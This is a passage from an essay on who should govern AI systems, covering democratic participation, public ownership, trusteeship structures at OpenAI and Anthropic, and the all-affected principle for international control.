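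Robert Dahl made a related argument about companies in 1985. He held that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a firm. Both make rules that people must obey, and both can punish those who disobey, a state with fines or prison and a firm with dismissal. Employees can quit, which is the usual objection to this comparison, but citizens can also emigrate, and either may have to give up a great deal to leave.

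Furendal uses Dahl's analogy to support wider public control of AI companies, but Dahl was mainly thinking of a firm's employees. Applied to OpenAI, his argument would give votes to its staff but not to the billion or so people who use its products. To extend it to users, we would have to show that a chatbot's rules bind them much as a firm's rules bind its workers. That is plausible for someone whose job applications all go through the same model, but not for someone who asks it for recipes.

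### Whether experts should decide instead

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss who should choose the values that AI systems follow. They argue that if the only reason to consult the public is to get better rules, a panel of philosophers, doctors and lawyers would be preferable if it could write better ones. People may know their own interests better than experts do, but they sometimes seem to vote against those interests.

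Defenders of voting can appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If one of two options is correct, each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and the voters judge independently, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

| Who votes | Chance that each voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
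| 1,001 citizens | 51% | 74% |
| 1,000,001 citizens | 51% | Almost 100% |
| 1,001 citizens | 49% | 26% |
| 11 experts | 80% | 99% |

As Steingrüber and Baum point out, experts can use the Condorcet jury theorem too. The theorem also counts against the public if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. It assumes that voters judge independently, but a million voters who ask the same chatbot for advice may judge little better than one. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, although many people want a vote on AI's values because they doubt that anyone can establish one.

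Steingrüber and Baum think democrats do better with an argument that does not depend on results. They imagine an AI assistant that will not buy meat because of the values its developer gave it. To show that such decisions belong to the public and not to experts, a democrat must defend four claims:

1. The people who set an AI system's rules can coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified if they simply imposed the rules.
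3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Experts have no way of their own to prevent or justify it.

Whether the assistant coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. A user who can switch to another assistant, or walk to the butcher, is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan shop. If every shop took orders only through that assistant, she would be coerced. Experts could prevent this by ensuring that people could always choose among systems with different values.

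Experts might also try to justify their rules without claiming to know the moral truth. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be right and choosing the action with the best expected score. Suppose the developer of an AI assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that buying meat is fine, which the developer scores at +10, and a 20 per cent chance that it is gravely wrong, scored at −100. Refusing to buy meat scores 0 and buying it scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the assistant refuses, even though the developer thinks buying meat is probably fine. If the developer had chosen −30 instead of −100, buying would have scored +2 and the assistant would have bought the meat. The method can help a developer to be consistent, but whoever chooses the numbers still controls what the assistant does.

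Voting has a similar difficulty. Someone must decide who votes and by what procedure, and people who reject those rules may reject the result. People with very different values may also agree on so little that developers have to decide the rest.

Being able to choose between AI systems protects some people, but a benefit claimant cannot choose the welfare office's model, so she has a stronger claim to a democratic say than the meat-eater does. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public should decide everything. *The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests dividing the work so that residents decide a system's objectives, its limits and the risks they will accept, while experts contribute within those boundaries. This division is sensible but not always clear. For example, the number of false alarms a police camera may raise sounds like a technical setting, but it affects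 how many innocent people the police stop.

### Himmelreich's five objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to giving more people a direct part in more decisions about AI. Wielinga and Buijsman reply to several of them. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues answer sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025). Although they accept that democratization may have real drawbacks, they identify eight "traps", arguments against it that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions.

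Himmelreich first objects that AI does not need democratic authorization of its own. He accepts that pervasive effects on people's lives call for such authorization, but argues that AI has these effects only as part of an institution that already had them. A court that uses software to predict reoffending, for example, was sending people to prison long before it bought the software. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks could not exist without their algorithms. Their reply is convincing for those companies, but Himmelreich's argument is stronger for the court, provided that the court's existing authority covers the choice of software. The Dutch officials show how easily such choices can escape elected politicians.

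He also thinks that new forms of participation would duplicate existing government, since Europeans elect their parliaments and the EU already has an AI Act. Wielinga and Buijsman reply with the example of a law that permits generative AI as long as its output carries a watermark. Passing it would not mean that citizens had decided that firms may replace their translators with watermarked AI, because the law would leave that question open. But legislatures sometimes leave questions open on purpose, so that people can make their own choices. The reply works best when a law leaves a question open because nobody considered it.

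Participation takes time and money, and Himmelreich fears that it will be unjust because the people with the most to complain about have the least of both. A single parent with two jobs cannot spend evenings on a committee as easily as a retired lawyer. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern AI systems rather than design them, which takes less work. They also cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who likens some requests for marginalized people's help to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. *The urban right to AI* adds that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure and should weigh the cost of participation against the cost of harmful systems. Payment deals with much of the objection, but it probably won't remove the lawyer's advantage in speaking at meetings.

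Himmelreich's fourth objection is that public participation is "morally myopic": it leads people to overlook things and creates moral problems of its own. For instance, a long public argument about whether a chatbot is rude could distract everyone from the workers who label its training data. Zimmermann argues in *How to really democratize AI* that journalists and activists can help widen the debate. Several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria, and she wants civil society to expose deals like these before officials complete them. She admits that democracies are slow, vulnerable to misinformation and sometimes prone to ignoring experts, but thinks that control by company boards is worse. Boards also have blind spots, and outsiders have fewer chances to point them out.

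Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it, such as discrimination in hiring software. Wielinga and Buijsman think that a process that gave oppressed groups real influence would probably help, but they concede there may be better ways to solve such problems. A ban on discrimination with regular audits could well work faster than a citizens' panel. But an auditor cannot settle what counts as fair. If two groups have different average credit scores, a bank cannot both approve them at the same rate and apply the same cut-off to each. The people whose loans depend on that choice have a good claim to a say in it.

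Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This might mean requiring a welfare office to publish its reasons for buying a system and answer objections. His approach would deal with the Dutch algorithms about as well as Wielinga and Buijsman's proposals would. It offers less to people who object to a private company's rules, unless a public agency has authority over those rules.

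A more basic doubt is whether democratic control of large AI systems is possible. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) calls it illusory because large language models take enormous technical and organizational effort, and compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful bodies can run. Zimmermann answers that such fatalism is self-fulfilling, since power stays where it is if the public remains passive. The nuclear comparison also supports her side, because voters can decide whether a reactor should operate even if few of them could run it. In a 1978 referendum, Austrians rejected their country's finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf by less than one percentage point, and it never opened.

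### Public ownership

Changing who owns a company is the most direct way to change who makes its decisions. Furendal discusses four reasons for collective ownership of AI, but a tax could satisfy some of them without changing ownership.

| Reason for collective ownership | What the public would need | Whether money would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Companies trained their models on a common stock of data | A fair share of the value | Yes, through a grant or a basic income |
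| Automation may erode the taxes that pay for welfare | A new source of revenue | Probably, through taxes on capital or land |
| A few people make decisions that affect everyone | Representatives with authority inside the companies | No |
| Rich AI companies may limit what elected governments can do | Less concentrated economic power | No |

The argument about data begins with people such as the programmers who have answered questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. The company later sold AI developers access to their answers. One person's data is worth very little, and most people who sell their own earn only $5 to $15 a month, so Furendal treats the whole collection as a commons. He compares it to land, which the eighteenth-century writer Thomas Paine thought belonged to everyone. Paine thought that people who lost access to land when others made it private property should receive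 a grant at 21.

Critics reply that copying data leaves it available to others, as a hydroelectric plant leaves water in the river. Furendal answers that the first companies collected the data at a uniquely good time, before AI-generated text began to fill the internet. Even if he is right, the public is owed compensation rather than control, as in Paine's scheme, which compensated people but let landowners keep their land.

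Automation threatens the welfare state because machines pay no income tax. Furendal accepts that other taxes could replace the lost revenue, but sees a political advantage in ownership. Many people see taxes as confiscating money they have earned, while a dividend belongs to whoever owns the shares. He suggests requiring companies to give some of their profits, in the form of shares, to a citizens' fund, which could then pay everyone a basic income. This might be easier to defend than a tax, although existing shareholders could also call the transfer confiscation.

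A citizens' fund would also give the public some control, but only if its shares carried enough votes. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg could outvote a fund that owned every Class A share.

Furendal's other two reasons concern power, so money cannot address them. He argues that it is not enough for company managers to want what the public wants, because the public never authorized them and cannot hold them to account. He also worries that AI companies could become strong enough to undermine the regulations and taxes meant to restrain them. This is his strongest argument for changing owners, but a government too weak to regulate a company may also be too weak to take it over. Furendal could reply that a takeover has to succeed only once, while a regulation has to survive every new government. If so, a government that wants collective ownership should act before the companies grow stronger.

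One modest change would be to give civil society groups or a citizens' fund seats on company boards. A public representative on Meta's board of twelve would learn about plans early and could argue against them, but the other members could outvote her. With half the seats, public representatives could block a decision.

A public laboratory would add a new developer instead of taking over an existing one. Some Europeans want a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund together. Furendal thinks such a project could compete for staff, because many engineers want to advance knowledge as well as earn high salaries. The cost would be enormous. A smaller laboratory could offer a public option, a reliable service available to everyone at a fixed price. People who disliked a company's terms could use that instead, but the company would still set the rules for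 its own models.

Nationalization would go furthest, because the state would acquire a company's weights, its behaviour rules and its power to shut models down at once. Staff could still leave, and suppliers in other countries could refuse to sell. The serious danger, which worried Friedman, is that a state-owned laboratory could not refuse the government as Anthropic did over mass surveillance. Furendal grants that a small political elite can abuse collective ownership if the state is not democratically controlled. A nationalized laboratory would therefore need managers whom the government of the day could not dismiss at will, and courts that could stop the government from using the models against its opponents. The laboratory would also answer to only one country's voters, even if people all over the world used its models.

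Some critics fear that any form of collective ownership would slow innovation. Furendal replies that much private research already depends on publicly funded science, and that the pace of AI development should itself be decided democratically. Voters might choose to move quickly, and they might also decide that it is wasteful for several companies to spend billions building very similar models.

### What participation trials let people decide

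AI companies have also invited the public to help set their models' rules without giving up any ownership. Their best-known trials used quite different methods.

| Trial | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams with grants of $100,000 each | Designed and tested ways for the public to take part |
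| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discussed chatbots in small groups, questioned experts and answered surveys before and after |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Judged how models should behave, so that OpenAI could compare their views with its Model Spec |

Anthropic's trial came closest to putting the public's rules into a model. The company normally writes a "constitution", a list of principles, and trains its models to evaluate their own answers against it. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes from the public on an online platform called Polis. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a second constitution, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained one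 small model on each. According to Anthropic, the two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

The trial is good evidence that a developer can train a model on rules written by the public without making it less capable. But Anthropic kept its own constitution, and later added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3. Steingrüber and Baum explain that constitutional training is only a technique for putting principles into a model and works the same way whether experts or the public chose them.

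Participants in these trials influenced the companies but could not overrule them. OpenAI said when it announced its grants that the results would not be binding, and after its 2025 survey it adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested and declined others. Meta's forum produced advice, and Meta decided which of it to take. Good advice can improve a product, but *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that participation without power is not democratic, and that most projects ask people how to improve a system without letting them decide whether to have it.

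Company consultations can also use people's effort mainly for the company's benefit. Wielinga and Buijsman describe how members of a committee on a new AI system might help its owner introduce it more smoothly and profitably, while gaining little for the people they represent. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) interviewed some of OpenAI's ten teams and found an unspoken assumption that a representative public should agree on abstract principles for a single model, through a single procedure that works at very large scale. Moats and Ganguly favour other kinds of participation, perhaps not run by technology companies. The nurses on one hospital ward, for example, might learn more by deciding whether to keep a particular tool than by voting on whether AI should be "helpful".

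In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues are more hopeful about the company trials, which they regard as first steps. Their "Democracy Levels" framework sets milestones from consultation to real collective control, so that outsiders can judge how far a company has gone. By this standard, all four trials were close to the consultation end.

In 2009, Facebook, now Meta, began letting users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to follow the result if at least 30 per cent of them took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a proposal that included abolishing the voting system, and nearly nine in ten were against it. But Facebook had about a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if around 300 million had voted, which made the users' formal power to overrule the company almost impossible to use. Facebook abolished the votes.

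Even a vote with a reachable threshold can leave power with whoever sets the agenda. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three policies for a chatbot's answers to medical questions:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full answers | Answers with warnings | Refusal |
| B | Answers with warnings | Refusal | Full answers |
| C | Refusal | Full answers | Answers with warnings |

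Two of the three groups prefer full answers to answers with warnings, two prefer answers with warnings to refusal, and two prefer refusal to full answers. (Group C ranks answers with warnings last because it thinks warnings make bad advice look responsible.) No policy beats both of the others. If the company holds a vote between two policies and then a second vote between the winner and the remaining policy, the remaining policy always wins. The company could therefore get whichever result it wanted, even with an honest count, by choosing which policy to leave until the second vote.

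Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, deals with problems of this kind. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to the whole development of an AI system. They identify decisions in which the people affected could have a say, including whether to build the system, what data to collect, who labels the data and how, which type of model to use, and what to train it to do. For each decision, social choice theory offers tests for a good procedure. These can help a developer or regulator notice, for instance, that a voting method lets the chair decide the result.

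Bachmann and colleagues do not recommend particular institutions or report any trials, so their framework is more useful for judging a procedure than for getting a company to adopt one. They argue that questions about the process itself, such as how much weight to give each group's preferences, should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a citizens' council with expert advisers. Otherwise a company could use technical arguments to override the public's decisions.

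Some decisions do not suit panels of volunteers. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that democratic institutions and laws can settle certain values and norms better than participation in a particular project can. A ban on face recognition, for example, should not depend on who has time to volunteer. Legislatures could combine the two methods by giving a panel authority over a limited question. A law might let a randomly chosen group of citizens decide how the most widely used chatbots describe parties and candidates before an election, with a right of appeal to the courts. Developers would then have to follow the panel's decision, which no developer has had to do so far.

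## The case for holding AI in trust: companies and foundations as trustees

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body, charged with serving humanity, special powers over the company's board, though neither company has ever let the public overrule it. These are attempts at trusteeship, in which one party holds control under an enforceable duty to use it for others. Trusteeship demands less of the public than democratic control does. People don't have to attend meetings or judge a chatbot's rules, as long as the trustees do their duty and someone can act when they don't.

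### The parts of a trust

Suppose a woman leaves her house to a lawyer in trust for her ten-year-old grandson. She is the settlor, who sets up the trust and writes its terms. The lawyer is the trustee, and the boy is the beneficiary. The lawyer becomes the legal owner and may rent out or sell the house, but only for the boy's benefit.

He owes the boy loyalty and care. Under the duty of loyalty, he may not profit from his position, and courts have enforced this very strictly. In the English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease himself. The court still made him hold it for the child and hand over the profits. Under the duty of care, the trustee must manage the property as a prudent person would, for example by insuring the house.

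If the lawyer breaks either duty, the boy can sue through an adult who represents him, and a court can order repayment or appoint a new trustee. A trust is hard to enforce if nobody can sue. A charitable trust benefits the public, so in the United States a state's attorney general usually sues on the public's behalf. Delaware also allows "purpose trusts", which serve a stated aim instead of named people, and whose terms can specify who may enforce them.

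### The state as a trustee

John Locke used the idea of a trust to explain why governments answer to the people. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he called the legislature's authority "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", which the people may take back if legislators betray it. In a family trust, a judge decides whether the trustee has broken his duty. Locke saw no judge on earth above both people and government, so he held that the people must decide, and may resist by force if necessary.

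In Locke's theory, the people set up the trust that benefits them, but OpenAI's founders gave themselves the job of acting for humanity. The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent have a theory of public authority that doesn't depend on an original agreement. Drawing on Kant, they compare the state to a parent. A child never consented to her parents' authority, but they owe her care because they have power over her and she can't protect herself from it. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a state likewise owes fiduciary duties to everyone under its power, and must neither use them merely as means nor dominate them.

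They are writing about public authority. If their reasoning extended to companies, OpenAI would owe duties to the people its models affect, whether or not it had promised anything, but it would not gain a right to its power. Someone who takes over a neighbour's farm owes her honest accounts while he runs it, but providing them doesn't give him the right to run it.

Another legal scholar, Seth Davis, objects that fiduciary law works badly for governments because the public has no single interest to be loyal to. The difficulty is at least as great for AI. Two trustees can both be loyal to humanity and still disagree about whether to release a medical model quickly for the patients it will save or wait because of the people it might harm. Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that when a fiduciary serves many people, loyalty means acting fairly and reasonably between them. That rules out favouring one's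 friends, but it leaves a wide range of choices on which a court would probably defer to the trustees.

### Why AI might need trustees

A developer may have only days to decide whether to withdraw a dangerous model. No electorate can vote that fast, and much of the evidence may be too sensitive to publish. But a board of five trustees could read the test results and meet the same evening.

Trustees can add independence from the profits to the speed and expertise that a chief executive already has. This matters because a company is tempted to cut short its testing when a rival is about to launch a product. Governments give central banks control of interest rates for a similar reason, since a politician facing an election is tempted to cut rates and leave her successor to deal with the inflation.

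Anthropic makes a related argument in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs and benefits of dealing with it. The general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge the company for harms such as a risk to national security. Ordinary company law makes this worse, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

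Elections also exclude future generations, children and foreigners, though a frontier model may affect all of them. Trust law has long dealt with people who can't speak for themselves. In a dispute over a family trust, a court can appoint someone to represent grandchildren who have not yet been born. The need to represent such people is the best argument for trustees of AI, because including more living adults in decisions would still leave them out. The argument applies to decisions with very long-lasting effects, such as whether to train a system that nobody could later shut down, but has little bearing on a chatbot's tone.

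The legal elements of a trust suggest four questions to ask of anyone who claims to hold AI on humanity's behalf: who chooses the trustees, who can remove them, who can enforce their duty, and what happened when fulfilling that duty became expensive. OpenAI has the longer record on the last question.

### OpenAI's non-profit and its company

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in its 2018 charter it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically take effect when the rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But the charter is a statement of principles,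 and it names nobody who could sue OpenAI for breaking that promise.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in charge. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back within four days and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal.

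OpenAI's directors may have judged Altman wrongly, and they explained themselves badly. But they had the legal power to dismiss him, and pressure from employees who had no vote overturned their decision in less than a week. Many of those employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. A trustee who falls out with the tenants of a house still has the house, but much of an AI company's value lies in its employees, who can resign.

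At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It changed course in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares.

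The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions. The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also give notice of major changes to its governance.

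Stokel-Walker reports that Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, considers these powers stronger than those in earlier proposals that would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants. But Altman, or a designated alternative, still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee must be willing to overrule him. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

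The foundation's shares give it a further conflict of interest. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI, which would make the shares worth about $220 billion. If delaying a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $22 billion that it could have spent on good causes. Its directors could therefore approve a risky release without seeking any personal gain.

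Elon Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original purpose, claiming among other things a breach of charitable trust. According to NewsX's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Trial To Sam Altman*, he argued that he had given $38 million for non-profit research, not commercial expansion. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

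The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, because he ran a competing AI company and would have gained from OpenAI's troubles.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders didn't think that was enough. The status permits directors to put the public ahead of profit, but it doesn't make them accountable to the public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate what the status permits. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

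Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give directors a reason to use this freedom. It is a Delaware purpose trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors but gives it no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original timetable, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

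Anthropic adopted new rules for its stock market debut on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that the trust would elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders would get a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of the seven can direct them.

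Anthropic's trust elects three of the company's seven directors by itself, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, though most accounts put the number at four. Shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who may cast the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee must approve that director's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control this committee. One of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on it under an exemption from the usual stock exchange rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

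A vacancy could therefore decide a vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026, before the new rules took effect, and that the chief executive broke any tie. If the tie-breaking rule still applies, three directors chosen by the trust could lose to three chosen by the founders whenever the seventh seat is empty.

Even a board majority gives the trustees only indirect power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves and must rely on their directors to do it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop some company decisions. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous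 model.

Shareholders had final authority over the trust's powers if a large enough supermajority of them agreed. In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. But a "failsafe" let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic defended this as a precaution because the trust's design was experimental. That is reasonable, since a badly designed trust that nobody could change might do lasting harm.

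By the time of the share sale, dissolving the trust required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model a few months for extra tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

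Any one founder can prevent this by refusing, which is a substantial safeguard as long as the seven think independently. But they have similar financial interests, since each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, although they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The company's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. Anthropic's employees could help defeat the trustees by voting, much as OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

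The trust may gain power over time, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. The board would then move to staggered terms, as Meta's would if Zuckerberg lost his majority. The hardest decisions about AI could come before the trust has that much control.

### The four questions applied to both

| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
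|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the trustees? | The sitting directors | The sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic; the company's board chose the first five |
| Who can remove them? | Fellow directors, or a court if an attorney general proves serious misconduct | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term; founders and shareholders can dissolve the whole trust |
| Who can enforce the duty? | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Anthropic and groups of long-standing shareholders |
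| What happened under commercial pressure? | Staff and investors reversed the board's main decision; officials later helped to preserve the non-profit's control | No public clash has tested it; the company's share sale increased the founders' formal power |

Both bodies choose their own successors, which can help a good group protect its values but also lets a complacent one keep choosing people like itself. Frazier calls Anthropic's reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trust's recruits include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge whose background in law and international affairs Anthropic emphasised, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. They are distinguished and probably hard to bully. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety, which weakens the argument from expertise. Christiano,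 the safety researcher on OpenAI's foundation board, was one of Anthropic's first five trustees.

The two structures differ most on enforcement. The trust's lawyers, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, wrote that the company can enforce the trust, and so can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These are the parties whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance against everyone else's. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how large a stake a shareholder needs. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outsider's reading of the company's earlier founding document, finds protections for the trust that are consistent with a sincere attempt at independence. It also cautions that someone without legal training could miss a loophole.

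Public benefit status adds little. Shareholders can sue if directors fail to balance profit against purpose, but Delaware law states that directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public purpose. Humanity, the beneficiary of Anthropic's mission, therefore has no right to sue over it. The company must report on its progress only to shareholders, and only every other year, as Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* explains.

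OpenAI's structure does better on enforcement because elected officials can go to court for the public, and the 2025 conditions, which they negotiated without a trial, gave them specific terms to enforce. Anthropic's structure does better on loyalty because its trustees gain nothing when its share price rises. A stronger design would combine trustees who have no financial stake with a public official who can sue them.

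### Whether a kind trustee is still a master

People who care about domination will object that a trustee has a master's power, even if it promises to use that power kindly. Kant wrote in 1793 that a government which treated its people as a father treats his children would be the greatest despotism imaginable, even if it meant well. Trusts exist largely for people who can't manage their own affairs, but most people affected by AI are adults, and they may resent having someone else decide what is good for them.

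Defenders of trusteeship reply that a true trustee is not a master, because domination requires the power to interfere at will and with impunity. A trustee lacks that power when a court can order her to explain herself, pay for her wrongs and leave her post, even if she makes every daily decision. English law gives some beneficiaries even more power. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), the court let a young man take shares at 21 that he was due to receive at 25, because nobody else had an interest in them. Adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property can therefore end the trust and take the property. Locke gives the people a similar right against their government.

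The reply succeeds only if the people who can enforce the duty and remove the trustee are independent of her and answer to those she serves. The power to dissolve Anthropic's trust fails this condition because the founders and shareholders hold it, and the trust is meant to restrain them. OpenAI's arrangement partly meets the condition. An attorney general is independent of the company and answers to voters, but can act only after learning that something has gone wrong, and Aprill points out that such companies have to publish very little about how they are run.

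Legislators could bring practice closer to the theory by requiring frontier developers with such trusts to publish the trust agreement and by letting courts or scientific academies choose some of the trustees. They could also give an official the right to sue on behalf of people the models affect, including those not yet born. Like the managers of a nationalized laboratory, this official would have to be independent of the government of the day.

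These changes would largely satisfy Pettit, who wants checks on power. They would satisfy Kolodny less, because he wants equal opportunity for influence, and a beneficiary with a right to sue still has far less opportunity than a trustee. No arrangement can give future generations equal influence, so Kolodny's complaint is strongest for living adults whom a trustee could have consulted.

Many of those adults live outside the United States. A Kenyan who relies on ChatGPT for her work depends on officials in California and Delaware to enforce OpenAI's duty to humanity, and she can't vote for them.

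## The case for international control as a common heritage of humankind

If the United States nationalized OpenAI and Americans ran it by fair votes, about 96 per cent of the world's people, including ChatGPT's users in Kenya, would still have no say in it. Supporters of international control want many states to hold the most powerful AI systems jointly. Some appeal to the common heritage of humankind, a principle that international law applies to the deep seabed.

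### Who counts as the public

A group can't vote on who its members are without first deciding who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. One answer is the all-affected principle, which Robert Dahl stated in 1970: everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024) applies a version of this principle to AI. It argues that a small group of people in rich countries now makes decisions that plausibly expose everyone to severe risks, and that these decisions need a process that represents the interests of everyone affected.

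The principle can give odd results. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know what it is, and that depends partly on who votes. He concluded that anyone whom a possible decision might affect has a claim to a vote, so almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything.

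A more moderate version gives people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose a country of 100 million people is deciding whether to train a powerful model, and each citizen has ten times as much at stake as each of the 8 billion people elsewhere. If votes were proportional to stakes, the citizens would have 1 billion votes out of 9 billion, or about 11 per cent. Small risks to many outsiders can therefore outweigh large local interests. But someone has to measure the stakes, and citizens and outsiders would probably disagree about the factor of ten.

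Some critics would give a say to the people a decision binds, rather than to everyone it affects. On this view, Kenyans should make Kenya's laws, even though Kenyan trade policy affects Ugandans. Foreigners would have a say over an AI model that binds them much as a law would, for instance when their own welfare office relies on it. They would have no say over a model that could help someone start a pandemic, even though the pandemic might kill them, because the model doesn't bind anyone.

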